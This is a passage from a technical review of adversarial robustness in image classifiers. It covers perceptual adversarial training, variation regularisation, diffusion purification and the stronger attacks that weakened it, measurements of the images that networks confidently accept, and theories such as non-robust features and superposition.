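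Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019, revised in 2023) later expanded the benchmark and moved it to the full ImageNet dataset. Four of its eight main attacks (warping, JPEG, snow and Gabor noise) come from the earlier version. The four new ones overlay wood-like rings (Wood) or coloured polygons (Kaleidoscope), shift the colours within horizontal bars (Glitch), or reduce parts of the picture to coarse blocks (Pixel). A study with human participants checked that the pictures keep their meaning at the strength used here, so the classifiers fail on pictures in which people can generally still recognise the object. The table gives plain accuracy in per cent.

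| Model and training | Clean | L∞, 4/255 | Mean of eight attacks | JPEG | Warping | Wood | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 23.9 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, L2 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 39.0 | 23.8 | 47.9 | 2.5 |
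| ViT-base, L∞ 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 26.3 | 47.2 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 34.4 | 16.1 |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger starting point, but for these two ResNet-50s, the L2-trained network's whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Excluding that attack, the L∞-trained network averages 10.4% and the L2-trained one 10.2%.

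The large conventional network in the last row has no robustness to L∞ or JPEG attacks, yet it withstands warping and Kaleidoscope better than any adversarially trained model in the table. It is larger than those models and was trained on more images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, but it does show that accuracy under one attack is a poor guide to accuracy under another. DINOv2, an even larger model trained on unlabeled images, had the highest mean in the benchmark, 27.7%, without adversarial training.

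The ConvNeXt-base model trained at 4/255 correctly labels nearly half the images under the wood-ring pattern but only one in forty under the coloured polygons. Both patterns are plainly visible and neither hides what the object is, so a person looking at the altered pictures would not easily guess these results.

### Training with a distance that imitates perception

Training against several attacks at once protects only against those on the list. Laidlaw and colleagues instead tried to train against everything that people would fail to notice. As no formula for human perception exists, they used LPIPS, a distance computed by a neural network. It works as follows:

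1. Put both images through an image classifier and record the activity of its units at several layers.
2. At each position in each layer, rescale the activity to length 1, then divide by the square root of the layer's size.
3. Join all the numbers for one image into a long vector, φ(x).
4. Take the L2 distance between the two vectors, d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

Under LPIPS, two pictures are close if a network processes them in nearly the same way, even when a slight warp has changed thousands of pixel values. Equally noticeable attacks of different kinds have similar LPIPS distances, but their L∞ and L2 distances differ widely. An L∞ or L2 limit large enough to cover all of them would make training fail.

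To compare the distance with human judgments, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers pairs of images, each made up of a photograph and an adversarial version of it in random order. Each image appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank between them, and the participant answered "same" or "different". The study covered seven attacks at three strengths and collected 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the two images were identical, participants answered "different" 4.1% of the time.

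An attack's average LPIPS distance correlated strongly with how often people noticed it (r = 0.94), much more strongly than L2 distance did. The LPIPS distances were computed with AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so it doesn't show that LPIPS distance predicts which individual altered images people will notice. Participants judged only whether two images differed, not whether the object still belonged to its class.

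Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) keeps the min-max objective but replaces the pixel budget with a limit on perceptual distance, d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε. One version measures this distance with the network being trained (PAT-self), and the other uses a fixed AlexNet. The training attack maximizes the loss minus a penalty for exceeding the limit. A more thorough but much slower version of this attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), is used for testing.

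The following results are accuracies on ImageNet-100, in per cent. An image counts under "all five" only if the model classifies it correctly under all five attacks in the columns before it.

| Training | Clean | Warping | Recolouring | JPEG | L2 | L∞ | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 81.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 10.8 | 3.7 | 55.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
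| L2 | 75.3 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 56.6 | 41.0 | 46.1 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Warping | 77.1 | 65.3 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Recolouring | 90.1 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAT-self | 72.6 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 53.0 | 37.7 | 45.0 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

Ordinary adversarial training generalises least when the training attack is warping or recolouring. Training on either one gives good protection against that attack and almost none against any other. PAT-self was trained on none of the five attacks, but it classified 32.5% of images correctly under every one of them, compared with 12.3% for the best competitor. On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet version was also more accurate under warping than the model trained specifically against it (64.5% compared with 53.9%).

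An accuracy of one third is still low for a model that labels 73% of unaltered images correctly, and LPA reduced it to 2.4%. The best CIFAR-10 model retained 9.8% accuracy under LPA, even though its training budget was twice the test budget. The faster attack used in training had evidently missed many perturbations that LPA found. Adversarial patches, which cover part of the image with a conspicuous pattern, fall outside the perceptual budget.

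Which images a model fails on also depends on the attack. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the images vulnerable to L2 perturbations only partially overlapped with those vulnerable to warping, whereas LPA succeeded on nearly all images in either group. Earlier work found that models trained with different versions of adversarial training tend to fail on the same images, but it compared them under only one kind of attack. A list of the images a model fails on under one attack may therefore be of limited use against another.

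### When robustness carries over

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, worked out a condition under which training against one set of changes should also help against a larger one. Call the training set of changes S and the attacker's set T, where T includes all of S and more. They split the network into a feature extractor h, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier g, which turns those numbers into an answer. The variation of the features over a set N is the greatest distance between the features of any two images in the set, averaged over the data:

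V(h, N) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

The argument then takes two steps. For a given photograph, consider the altered version with the highest loss in S and the one with the highest loss in T. Both belong to T, so on average their features are at most V(h, T) apart. If g can stretch distances by at most a factor σ, and the loss can grow by at most ρ for each unit of change in the output, then:

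worst-case loss on T − worst-case loss on S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

Robustness therefore carries over if the features change little across the attacker's whole set, T. But the developer doesn't know T and can only measure V(h, S). Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function s, an increasing function with s(0) = 0 and V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)). If such a function exists, reducing variation under the training attack also lowers the upper limit on variation under the unknown attack.

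Two simple features show what the assumption requires. Suppose that S is the L∞ box at 4/255 and that T adds all L2 perturbations up to size 3. The average of all pixel values can vary over a range of 8/255 within S. The L2 perturbations can move it only about half as far, so they don't widen that range. A single pixel value also has a range of 8/255 within S, but L2 perturbations can take it anywhere from 0 to 1, which is about 32 times as wide. Because the two features have the same range within S, training on S does not favor the average over the single pixel.

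Dai and colleagues proved that a linear expansion function exists between such norm-based sets if the features are linear and satisfy a technical condition. If S contains only the unaltered image, none exists in general, because the variation on S is then zero however much the features vary elsewhere. They had no proof for neural networks, but they computed both variations for 315 saved versions of small CIFAR-10 networks, using four pairs of L∞ and L2 threat models. For each pair, a straight line with a fairly low slope bounded the points. They warn that the limit on the loss can be very loose and may not predict the loss under an unforeseen attack well.

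The theory suggests a remedy called variation regularisation, which adds the penalty λ · max ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ to adversarial training. PGD searches for the two altered versions of the same image, x′ and x″, that maximise this distance. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent. In each of the last four columns, the attacker may use either the training attack or the additional attack named.

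| Training | Clean | Training attack alone | L∞ 12/255 | L2 1 | Warping | Any attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ 8/255 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 28.1 | 24.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| L∞ 8/255 with penalty | 72.9 | 48.8 | 33.7 | 24.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| L2 0.5 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 6.4 | 34.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| L2 0.5 with penalty | 85.2 | 67.4 | 13.4 | 40.7 | 34.4 | 11.8 |

The penalty had a large effect on warping, though nothing in either training set resembles it. With the penalty, the L∞-trained model lost 10 points of clean accuracy and gained nothing against L2 attacks. Adding the penalty to PAT on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under LPA from 9.8% to 30.8%, but accuracy against the combination of L∞, L2, warping and recolouring rose by only one point, to 28.8%. Kaufmann and colleagues also found a modest gain when testing the methods on 100 ImageNet classes with their own eight attacks. The best model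 trained with a pixel norm averaged 22.6% accuracy, PAT 26.2%, and PAT with the penalty 29.5%.

Developers can compute variation to get some warning of how fast a model will deteriorate outside its training set. Variation depends on the network's internal features, so a person who sees only the picture cannot compute it.

### Cleaning the image first

Adversarial purification leaves the classifier alone and tries to remove the perturbation before classification. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. Their method, DiffPure, has three steps:

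1. Add random noise to the incoming image, enough to drown a small perturbation but not the object.
2. Run the diffusion model to remove the noise, which produces a clean-looking picture.
3. Give that picture to an ordinary classifier.

Neither network trains on adversarial examples, but in practice the defence still depends on the kind of attack, because the developer has to choose the amount of noise and the best amount differed between attacks. The defence needed twice as much diffusion time against spatial warping as against L∞ perturbations.

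In tests published in 2022, DiffPure kept 70.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, 70.9% at an L2 budget of 1 and 55.0% under warping, compared with 30.2%, 34.9% and 46.4% for PAT-self. DiffPure's lead was much smaller under warping, where the AlexNet version of PAT had done better. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that DiffPure was slow and could not defend against colour changes, to which diffusion models are sensitive.

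The measured robustness depended on how well the attacker could calculate gradients through the many denoising steps. Storing every step takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) found that numerical errors in this method weakened the attack. Lee and Kim replaced the long denoising process with a shorter one that removes the same amount of noise, and calculated its gradient directly. They also averaged the gradient over 20 random runs at each step of PGD, because the defence adds different noise every time.

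Accuracy at 8/255 fell from 74.4% with adjoint gradients to 46.8% with direct ones. AutoAttack was much weaker here, leaving accuracy at 63.6%. Accuracy fell further for two other purification methods, from 75.6% to 24.1% for GDMP, which also uses diffusion, and from 47.2% to zero for DISCO, which does not.

Other groups got almost the same figure for DiffPure using their own attacks, with 46.88% in *DiffAttack* (2023) and 45.83% in *ADBM* (2024). These results put DiffPure well below the best adversarially trained models at the same L∞ budget. The L2 figure dropped less, to 79.5% at a budget of 0.5 in Lee and Kim's tests, so purification does seem to protect against both L∞ and L2 attacks without training for either. The 55.0% for warping relied on the same adjoint gradients as the original L∞ figure, so it is probably too high as well.

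The randomness of purification causes a further problem, because an attacker can submit the same adversarial image repeatedly and get fresh noise each time, whereas most tests purify each image only once. If the image has a 10% chance of fooling the system on each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that single tests underestimate this risk. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, prove that gradient-based attacks act mainly on the diffusion model, steering it to produce adversarial images itself. According to *DiffBreak*, the defence collapses once the evaluation allows for randomness and repeated submission. *Keep It Real* (2025) found a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% after 100 steps of PGD on just 64 images that the system had classified correctly, though it tested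 a weak version of the defence with only nine diffusion steps.

Purification may not recover the original image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to local perturbations and found that they rarely remove the perturbations, mostly smoothing them into a consistent change in one direction. Diffusion purifiers also noticeably alter the structure of clean images. This explains why these defences had looked strong against a popular attack shortcut that treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. Researchers have been slow to agree on how to evaluate such defences. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences, but still uses a version of it with full gradients so that its results are comparable with those for adversarial training.

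A randomised defence may label the same altered photograph correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. *Keep It Real* notes that random variation alone sometimes causes errors on images the system otherwise classifies correctly. Even someone who understood such a system perfectly could therefore predict only the probability that it would fail on each image.

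## How many images a robust classifier accepts that people would not

Most attacks look for a small change to a photograph that alters the model's answer. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) instead studied which of all possible images 18 CIFAR-10 networks would confidently assign to a class such as "cat". Ordinary networks accepted a huge variety of images that look like static to people. Adversarially trained networks accepted a narrower variety, though still far wider than that of real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues argue that this excess is why adversarial examples exist and why robust training has not removed them. Their measurements show a large gap between ordinary networks and people, but the size of the gap that remains for the most robust networks depends on how it is measured.

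### Sampling the accepted images

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. With values scaled from 0 to 1, all possible images together fill a cube. Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the part of the cube where the network gives c a probability above 90%:

PM = { x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

Here D is the number of pixel values. The researchers sample this region using PGD with a target class c and no perturbation budget. It starts from an image with random pixel values and raises the log-probability of c until the probability passes 90%.

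They collected up to a million images this way. The search failed for two combinations of network and class. One was the horse class in the network by Bartoldson and colleagues, which leads RobustBench. They left out models with gradient masking, which would have needed much more computation.

The next step was to estimate how many independent directions the sampled images vary in. The participation ratio uses the variances of the samples, λ₁ to λ_D, along D perpendicular directions chosen so that the variations are uncorrelated:

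participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Samples that vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others score 20 on the first estimate. The second estimate, two nearest neighbours (2NN), compares each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. These two distances become more alike as the dimension rises. The number of samples needed for an accurate 2NN estimate grows exponentially with the dimension, so the values for networks are lower bounds.

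| Images sampled | Pixel values | Participation ratio | 2NN estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network, one class | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks, one class | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | not measured |
| Ordinary ImageNet network, one class | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured |
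| CLIP, one text description | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The set of images it accepted for "a photo of a bedroom" had about the same dimension as the set it accepted for a string of random letters.

Across the 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with lower dimension by both estimates. The pattern also held on ImageNet, where Salvatore and colleagues lowered the threshold to 80% and measured only the participation ratio. They call the mismatch "exponential" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. For example, a cube with sides of length 2 has a volume of 4 in two dimensions and over a million in 20.

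### Why a larger region should be closer

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues treat the accepted region as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in the D-dimensional space of images. With d = 2 and D = 3, this would be a flat disc floating in a room. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

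where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term measures how far the image lies from the flat space that contains the ellipsoid. A random value between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the squared difference between two such values averages 1/6. Each of the D − d directions that the ellipsoid lacks therefore adds 1/6. The second term adds the remaining distance if the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge.

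For CIFAR-10, with D = 3,072, the first term takes these values:

- With d = 20, as for photographs, it is 3,052/6, or about 509.
- With d = 250, as for the most robust networks, it is about 470.
- With d = 3,060, as for an ordinary network, it is 2.
- With d = 3,072, when the ellipsoid extends in every direction, it is zero.

Two random images have an average squared distance of 512, so a 20-dimensional region is about as far from a random image as another random image is. In simulations with full-dimensional ellipsoids, the total squared distance fell to about 50.

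Real networks followed the same trend. The squared distance from the initial static to the accepted image was about 600 for the networks with the lowest dimension and close to zero for those with the highest. These distances are upper bounds, since the search may not find the nearest accepted image. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter than distances from static, but the two were strongly correlated across networks.

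The ellipsoid model explains the fragility of ordinary networks better than the remaining weakness of robust ones. In the model, reducing d from 3,060 to 250 already gives 92% of the distance expected at d = 20, which implies that the most robust networks have little left to gain. Yet AutoAttack still makes the best of them misclassify about a fifth of the images they otherwise label correctly.

The distances are also much larger than those in an attack. Changing every CIFAR-10 pixel value by 8/255 produces a squared L2 distance of only about 3. An untargeted attack can succeed with a change this small because it starts from a photograph and only needs some wrong class to score slightly higher than the correct one, without having to reach a region where the network is 90% confident.

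### What the accepted images look like

Salvatore and colleagues show images that four networks accepted for each of the ten classes. They single out a few classes as recognisable in the two more robust networks.

| Network | Robust accuracy (%) | Recognisable classes, with participation ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | none |
| Wong and colleagues, 2020 | 43.2 | none (lowest ratio 1,397, for dog) |
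| Wu and colleagues, 2020 | 60.0 | dog (307), horse (289) |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 71.1 | horse (140), dog (133), deer (80) |

The network by Wong and colleagues withstands AutoAttack on 43% of test photographs, but the images it accepts with over 90% confidence can look like static in every class. Its robustness near photographs gives people almost no guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Someone shown a static-like image that it accepts as a frog would wrongly predict that the network would not call it a frog.

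The deer images from Peng and colleagues' network are more encouraging, but they show only the results of one kind of search. The network may also accept images that look nothing like deer and that a search starting from static rarely finds. The researchers judged for themselves which images were recognisable and did not test this on other people.

The set of images that a robust network accepts has a lower dimension, but those images still vary differently from photographs. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in the two sets and found that they overlapped only slightly more than chance, even for the most robust networks. In photographs, coarse patterns are much stronger than fine detail, and power falls roughly with the square of spatial frequency. The images that ordinary networks accept have equal power at all frequencies, like white noise. For robust networks,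 the distribution of power is between that of white noise and that of photographs.

### What the dimension leaves out

The evidence that dimension causes vulnerability is correlational. The 18 networks differ in architecture, training data and training method, and none was trained specifically to have a lower-dimensional accepted region. Adversarial training could separately improve robustness and lower the measured dimension. A more direct test would be to train networks to reduce the dimension and see whether robust accuracy rises.

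The measured dimension also depends on where the search starts. A million images of unaltered static would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the 3,060 for the ordinary network, so the search evidently had to change the static very little. This is a real weakness, because the network will confidently call almost any static a cat after a slight adjustment. But the 3,060 figure describes only the part of the region near static. The region also includes the photographs that the network labels as cats with over 90% confidence, and a sample of those would have a ratio closer to 10.

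High dimension does not imply large volume. The classifier cannot give an image a probability above 90% for two classes, so the ten accepted regions cannot overlap. On average, each can fill at most a tenth of the cube, even if all ten have a participation ratio of 3,060. A region made of thin sheets or threads could pass close to every image while taking up almost no space.

The ratio can also fall without the region shrinking. If samples vary equally in all 3,072 directions and the variance in ten of them then grows 100-fold, the ratio drops to about 160, even though the samples vary as much as before in the other 3,062. In the robust networks, variance did shrink in some directions, but the ratio alone cannot show how much of its fall comes from this shrinkage.

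The fixed 90% threshold also complicates the comparison because robust networks are less confident. On CIFAR-10 photographs that they label correctly, ordinary networks often have a confidence of 95% or more, while robust networks typically have 60% to 70%. The threshold therefore excludes many real photographs from a robust network's region. Dividing all of a network's logits by a constant greater than 1 would shrink its region further without changing any of its decisions. Some of the relation between dimension and robustness may come from this lower confidence. Setting each network's threshold according to its confidence on real photographs would help to separate the effect of confidence from that of robustness.

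An earlier study with two of the same authors, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite trend using another method. It restricted the search to random flat slices of image space and measured how many dimensions a slice needed before it usually contained an image that the classifier assigned to the chosen class with at least 50% confidence. If a few dimensions are enough, the class region must be large.

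Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks had regions of over 3,000 dimensions by this measure, which agrees with the later result. But networks that were more robust to random noise and common image corruptions had higher-dimensional regions, as did wider networks and those trained on more images. Fort and colleagues tested no adversarially trained networks, so the two trends can both be true. However, a smaller region does not necessarily make a network more robust to every kind of change.

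### Photographs are only some of the images people recognise

Salvatore and colleagues use photographs of a class to represent the human perceptual manifold, but people would also confidently recognise a cat in a line drawing, in a negative, or through a layer of noise. Strictly speaking, the set of images that people recognise as a cat has all 3,072 dimensions, because a clear cat stays recognisable after a tiny change to any pixel value. The same is true of the set of images accepted by any network whose output varies smoothly. The comparison therefore concerns how widely the images spread in each direction, and photographs understate that spread for people.

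As a rough calculation, suppose ImageNet-sized pictures show a cat in the middle quarter and random static everywhere else. The static contributes about four times as much variance as the cats, spread thinly over more than 100,000 directions. This makes the total variance five times as large but hardly changes the sum of squared variances, so the participation ratio rises about 25-fold, from 20 to 500. On CIFAR-10, the same construction raises the ratio from 10 to about 230, close to the 250 of the most robust networks, though a cat only 16 pixels wide is harder to recognise.

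This correction leaves a large gap between people and ordinary networks, since 500 is far less than 130,000, but it may eliminate the gap between people and the most robust CIFAR-10 networks. To measure the second gap, researchers would need to show people images from a wide range of sources and include every image they confidently recognise.

Even the figure for photographs is disputed. Fort and colleagues reported a participation ratio of 260 for single CIFAR-10 classes, compared with about 10 in the later paper. If 260 were correct, the most robust networks would already match photographs. The lower figure is more credible, because Fort and colleagues also found that about 98 directions hold 90% of the variance, which means the ratio cannot exceed 98/0.9², or 121.

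Sample size is unlikely to explain the main result. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that the participation ratio is highly biased in small samples. But this bias makes a high-dimensional set appear to have fewer dimensions than it does, so it would make the measured gap between ordinary networks and photographs smaller than the real one.

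### Other explanations for the remaining weakness

Earlier geometric theories focused on the data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point out that natural images occupy few of the available dimensions, leaving an attacker many directions in which to move away from them. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved for a simple artificial dataset that even a small error rate limits the average distance from a point to the nearest error. Salvatore and colleagues consider their own explanation more useful because training can change the region that a network accepts, whereas developers cannot change the number of pixels or the nature of photographs.

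The theory of non-robust features concerns the patterns a network has learned. In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set intended to contain only robust features. For each photograph, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in the same way. A new network trained on the adjusted images, without adversarial training, became partly robust.

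The effect is weak at the usual budget. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and measured 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They conclude that the supposedly robust images still contain non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features may be small parts of the features people use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which would be one reason robust and non-robust features are hard to separate.

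Crawford and colleagues also found that some adversarial examples do not rely on such features. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starting weights and checked whether a perturbation that fooled the original also changed the copies' answers. A perturbation that did so had probably altered patterns that all the networks had learned from the data. One that didn't had exploited a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug.

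Small perturbations used against ordinary networks often exploited bugs, while larger ones mostly altered shared features. Adversarially trained networks resisted bugs well, and attacks on them substantially altered shared features only at a perturbation budget of about 32/255 on CIFAR-10, where people often see a different class too. Bugs are particularly hard to foresee because even testing a copy of the network with different starting weights does not reveal them.

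A third explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. This is possible if each feature corresponds to a direction and only a few are active at once. Because the directions overlap, an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features whose effects add up to a large change in one that matters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) reports that more superposition made small artificial networks more vulnerable and that adversarial training reduced superposition. It also reports indirect signs of the same reduction in an ImageNet network.

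If robustness requires less superposition, robust networks have room for fewer features, which would help explain why they lose clean accuracy. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links this idea to non-robust features, proposing that adversarial training removes them both because attackers can easily flip them and because they interfere with other features.

Superposition makes some failures predictable from a network's weights. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) calculated the best attack on small artificial networks from the overlaps between features. PGD found almost the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had enough units to keep the classes separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

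The prediction was weaker for image classifiers. When the ten CIFAR-10 classes were compressed into two dimensions, the overlaps between classes correlated at 0.89 with the attack's effects on classes other than the original and the target. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, although the network could still be attacked. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, and that no single explanation accounts for all of it. Their predictions also require the network's weights, so a person who has only the picture cannot make them.

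## Classifiers whose gradients look meaningful to people

Robust classifiers often have perceptually aligned gradients, which show people what the model would count as a dog or a frog. Researchers have asked whether the reverse also holds, and classifiers with readable gradients resist attack. Training for such gradients makes models more robust. But at the usual L∞ budget, attacks still turned 69% of the correct answers into wrong ones for the most robust CIFAR-10 network trained this way without adversarial examples. A 2024 design had readable perturbations and appeared very robust, but stronger attacks lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 62% to 11%.

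### From robustness to readable gradients

Kaur and colleagues repeated the large-perturbation test that Tsipras and colleagues had used on adversarially trained models, this time on networks defended by randomised smoothing. They aimed each attack at a chosen class, with an L2 budget of 40 on ImageNet, about 13 times the usual budget, and averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step.

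The altered images again resembled the target class. When the defence used heavy noise, the attack tended to produce a single coherent object, while with light noise it scattered parts of the object across the picture. Heavier noise also makes the defence more robust but less accurate. Most of these smoothed networks had trained with random noise and not on adversarial examples, so gradients can be readable without adversarial training.

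Gradients that look meaningful to people also do not require much robustness. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports them in models adversarially trained with small perturbations. These models are about as accurate as ordinary models but not highly robust.

Perturbations that fool one robust model often fool others. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) computed perturbations of up to 16/255 on four small ImageNet networks and tested them on eight larger, adversarially trained ones. The larger networks labelled 48.1% of the images correctly when the perturbations came from ordinary networks, but only 13.2% when they came from adversarially trained ones.

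### Training for readable gradients

To test the converse, Ganz and colleagues needed readable gradients without robust training, since otherwise the training itself could explain any robustness. They added a term to the ordinary loss:

L(f(x), y) + λ · Σ over classes t of [1 − cos(∇f_t(x), g(x, t))]

Here f_t is the logit for class t, and g(x, t) is a reference direction showing how image x should change to look more like class t. The cosine is 1 when the network's gradient points exactly along the reference, and λ sets the weight of the term. The neural harmonizer also shapes gradients, but its references come from human saliency maps.

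No one knows the correct reference directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes:

- **One image:** the difference between x and one fixed training picture of class t.
- **Class mean:** the difference between x and the average of all training pictures of class t.
- **Nearest neighbour:** the difference between x and the most similar picture from a limited sample of class t.
- **Diffusion model:** a direction calculated from an image generator.

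The generator estimates a score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. It can do this for pictures of one class or for pictures in general, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

∇ log p(t | x) = ∇ log p(x | t) − ∇ log p(x)

Subtracting the general score from the class score leaves the change that makes the image look more like class t specifically. With too little noise, the two scores are almost identical and their difference is meaningless to people, while with too much noise, the difference no longer relates to the image.

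Ganz and colleagues checked by eye that the gradients were readable, then ran AutoAttack. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and a vision transformer (ViT). The last column is calculated from the clean and L∞ accuracies.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy (%) | L2 0.5 (%) | L∞ 8/255 (%) | Correctly labelled images that the L∞ attack breaks (%) |
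|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| ResNet-18, one image | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 | 83 |
| ResNet-18, class mean | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 | 86 |
| ResNet-18, nearest neighbour | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 | 91 |
| ResNet-18, diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 | 69 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial, L∞ | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 | 54 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial, L2 | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 | 77 |
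| ViT, ordinary | 80.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 100 |
| ViT, one image | 78.1 | 15.5 | 0.2 | 100 |
| ViT, diffusion model | 85.8 | 61.0 | 22.1 | 74 |
| ViT, adversarial, L∞ | 62.2 | 42.8 | 24.6 | 60 |

Even a single reference picture per class gave the ResNet substantial L2 robustness, though it was never trained on perturbed images. With references from the diffusion model, it lost about 30% of its correct answers under the L2 attack, the same share as the network trained against L2 attacks. Protection was much weaker against L∞ attacks, perhaps because cosine similarity, like L2 distance, is a Euclidean measure. The one-image references gave the transformer almost no protection.

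The adversarially trained models in this comparison are weak. Other versions of the same method kept 44% to 49% accuracy at 8/255, and the best CIFAR-10 models keep over 70%. The new loss did best on STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training pictures, where adversarial training performs poorly. It kept 43.5% accuracy at 4/255, compared with 28.3% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it kept only 8.2% at 8/255, compared with 14.6% for adversarial training.

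Doubling the budgets gave a similarly mixed result on CIFAR-10. At an L2 budget of 1, the ResNet trained with diffusion references kept 30.4% accuracy, more than either adversarially trained network. At an L∞ budget of 16/255, it kept 1.9%, while the L∞-trained network kept 8.0%.

Ganz and colleagues also found that a larger λ made the gradients more readable and the model more robust. But a stronger gradient penalty might smooth the network in ways unrelated to readability. Training with reference directions that are equally regular but meaningless to people would help separate the two effects.

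Other work suggests that the size of the gradient matters more than its appearance. According to *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), penalising the sum of the gradient's absolute values on unaltered images achieves close to the best known robustness in networks with smooth activation functions. This works because, to a first approximation, an L∞ attack with budget ε can raise the loss by at most ε times that sum. Making gradients match the edges in the image, regardless of the gradients' size, achieved 60% of the best performance.

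### Robustness off the image manifold

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju explain why robust models tend to have readable gradients. They assume that photographs lie on a smooth surface with few dimensions, the data manifold. A small change to a photograph then has an on-manifold part, which leads to another natural-looking picture, and an off-manifold part, which leads away from natural pictures. They argue that robust models tend to have readable gradients because they react less to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones.

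Two ratios make this precise:

off-manifold share of the reaction = E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

off-manifold share of the gradient = ‖∇_off f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖²

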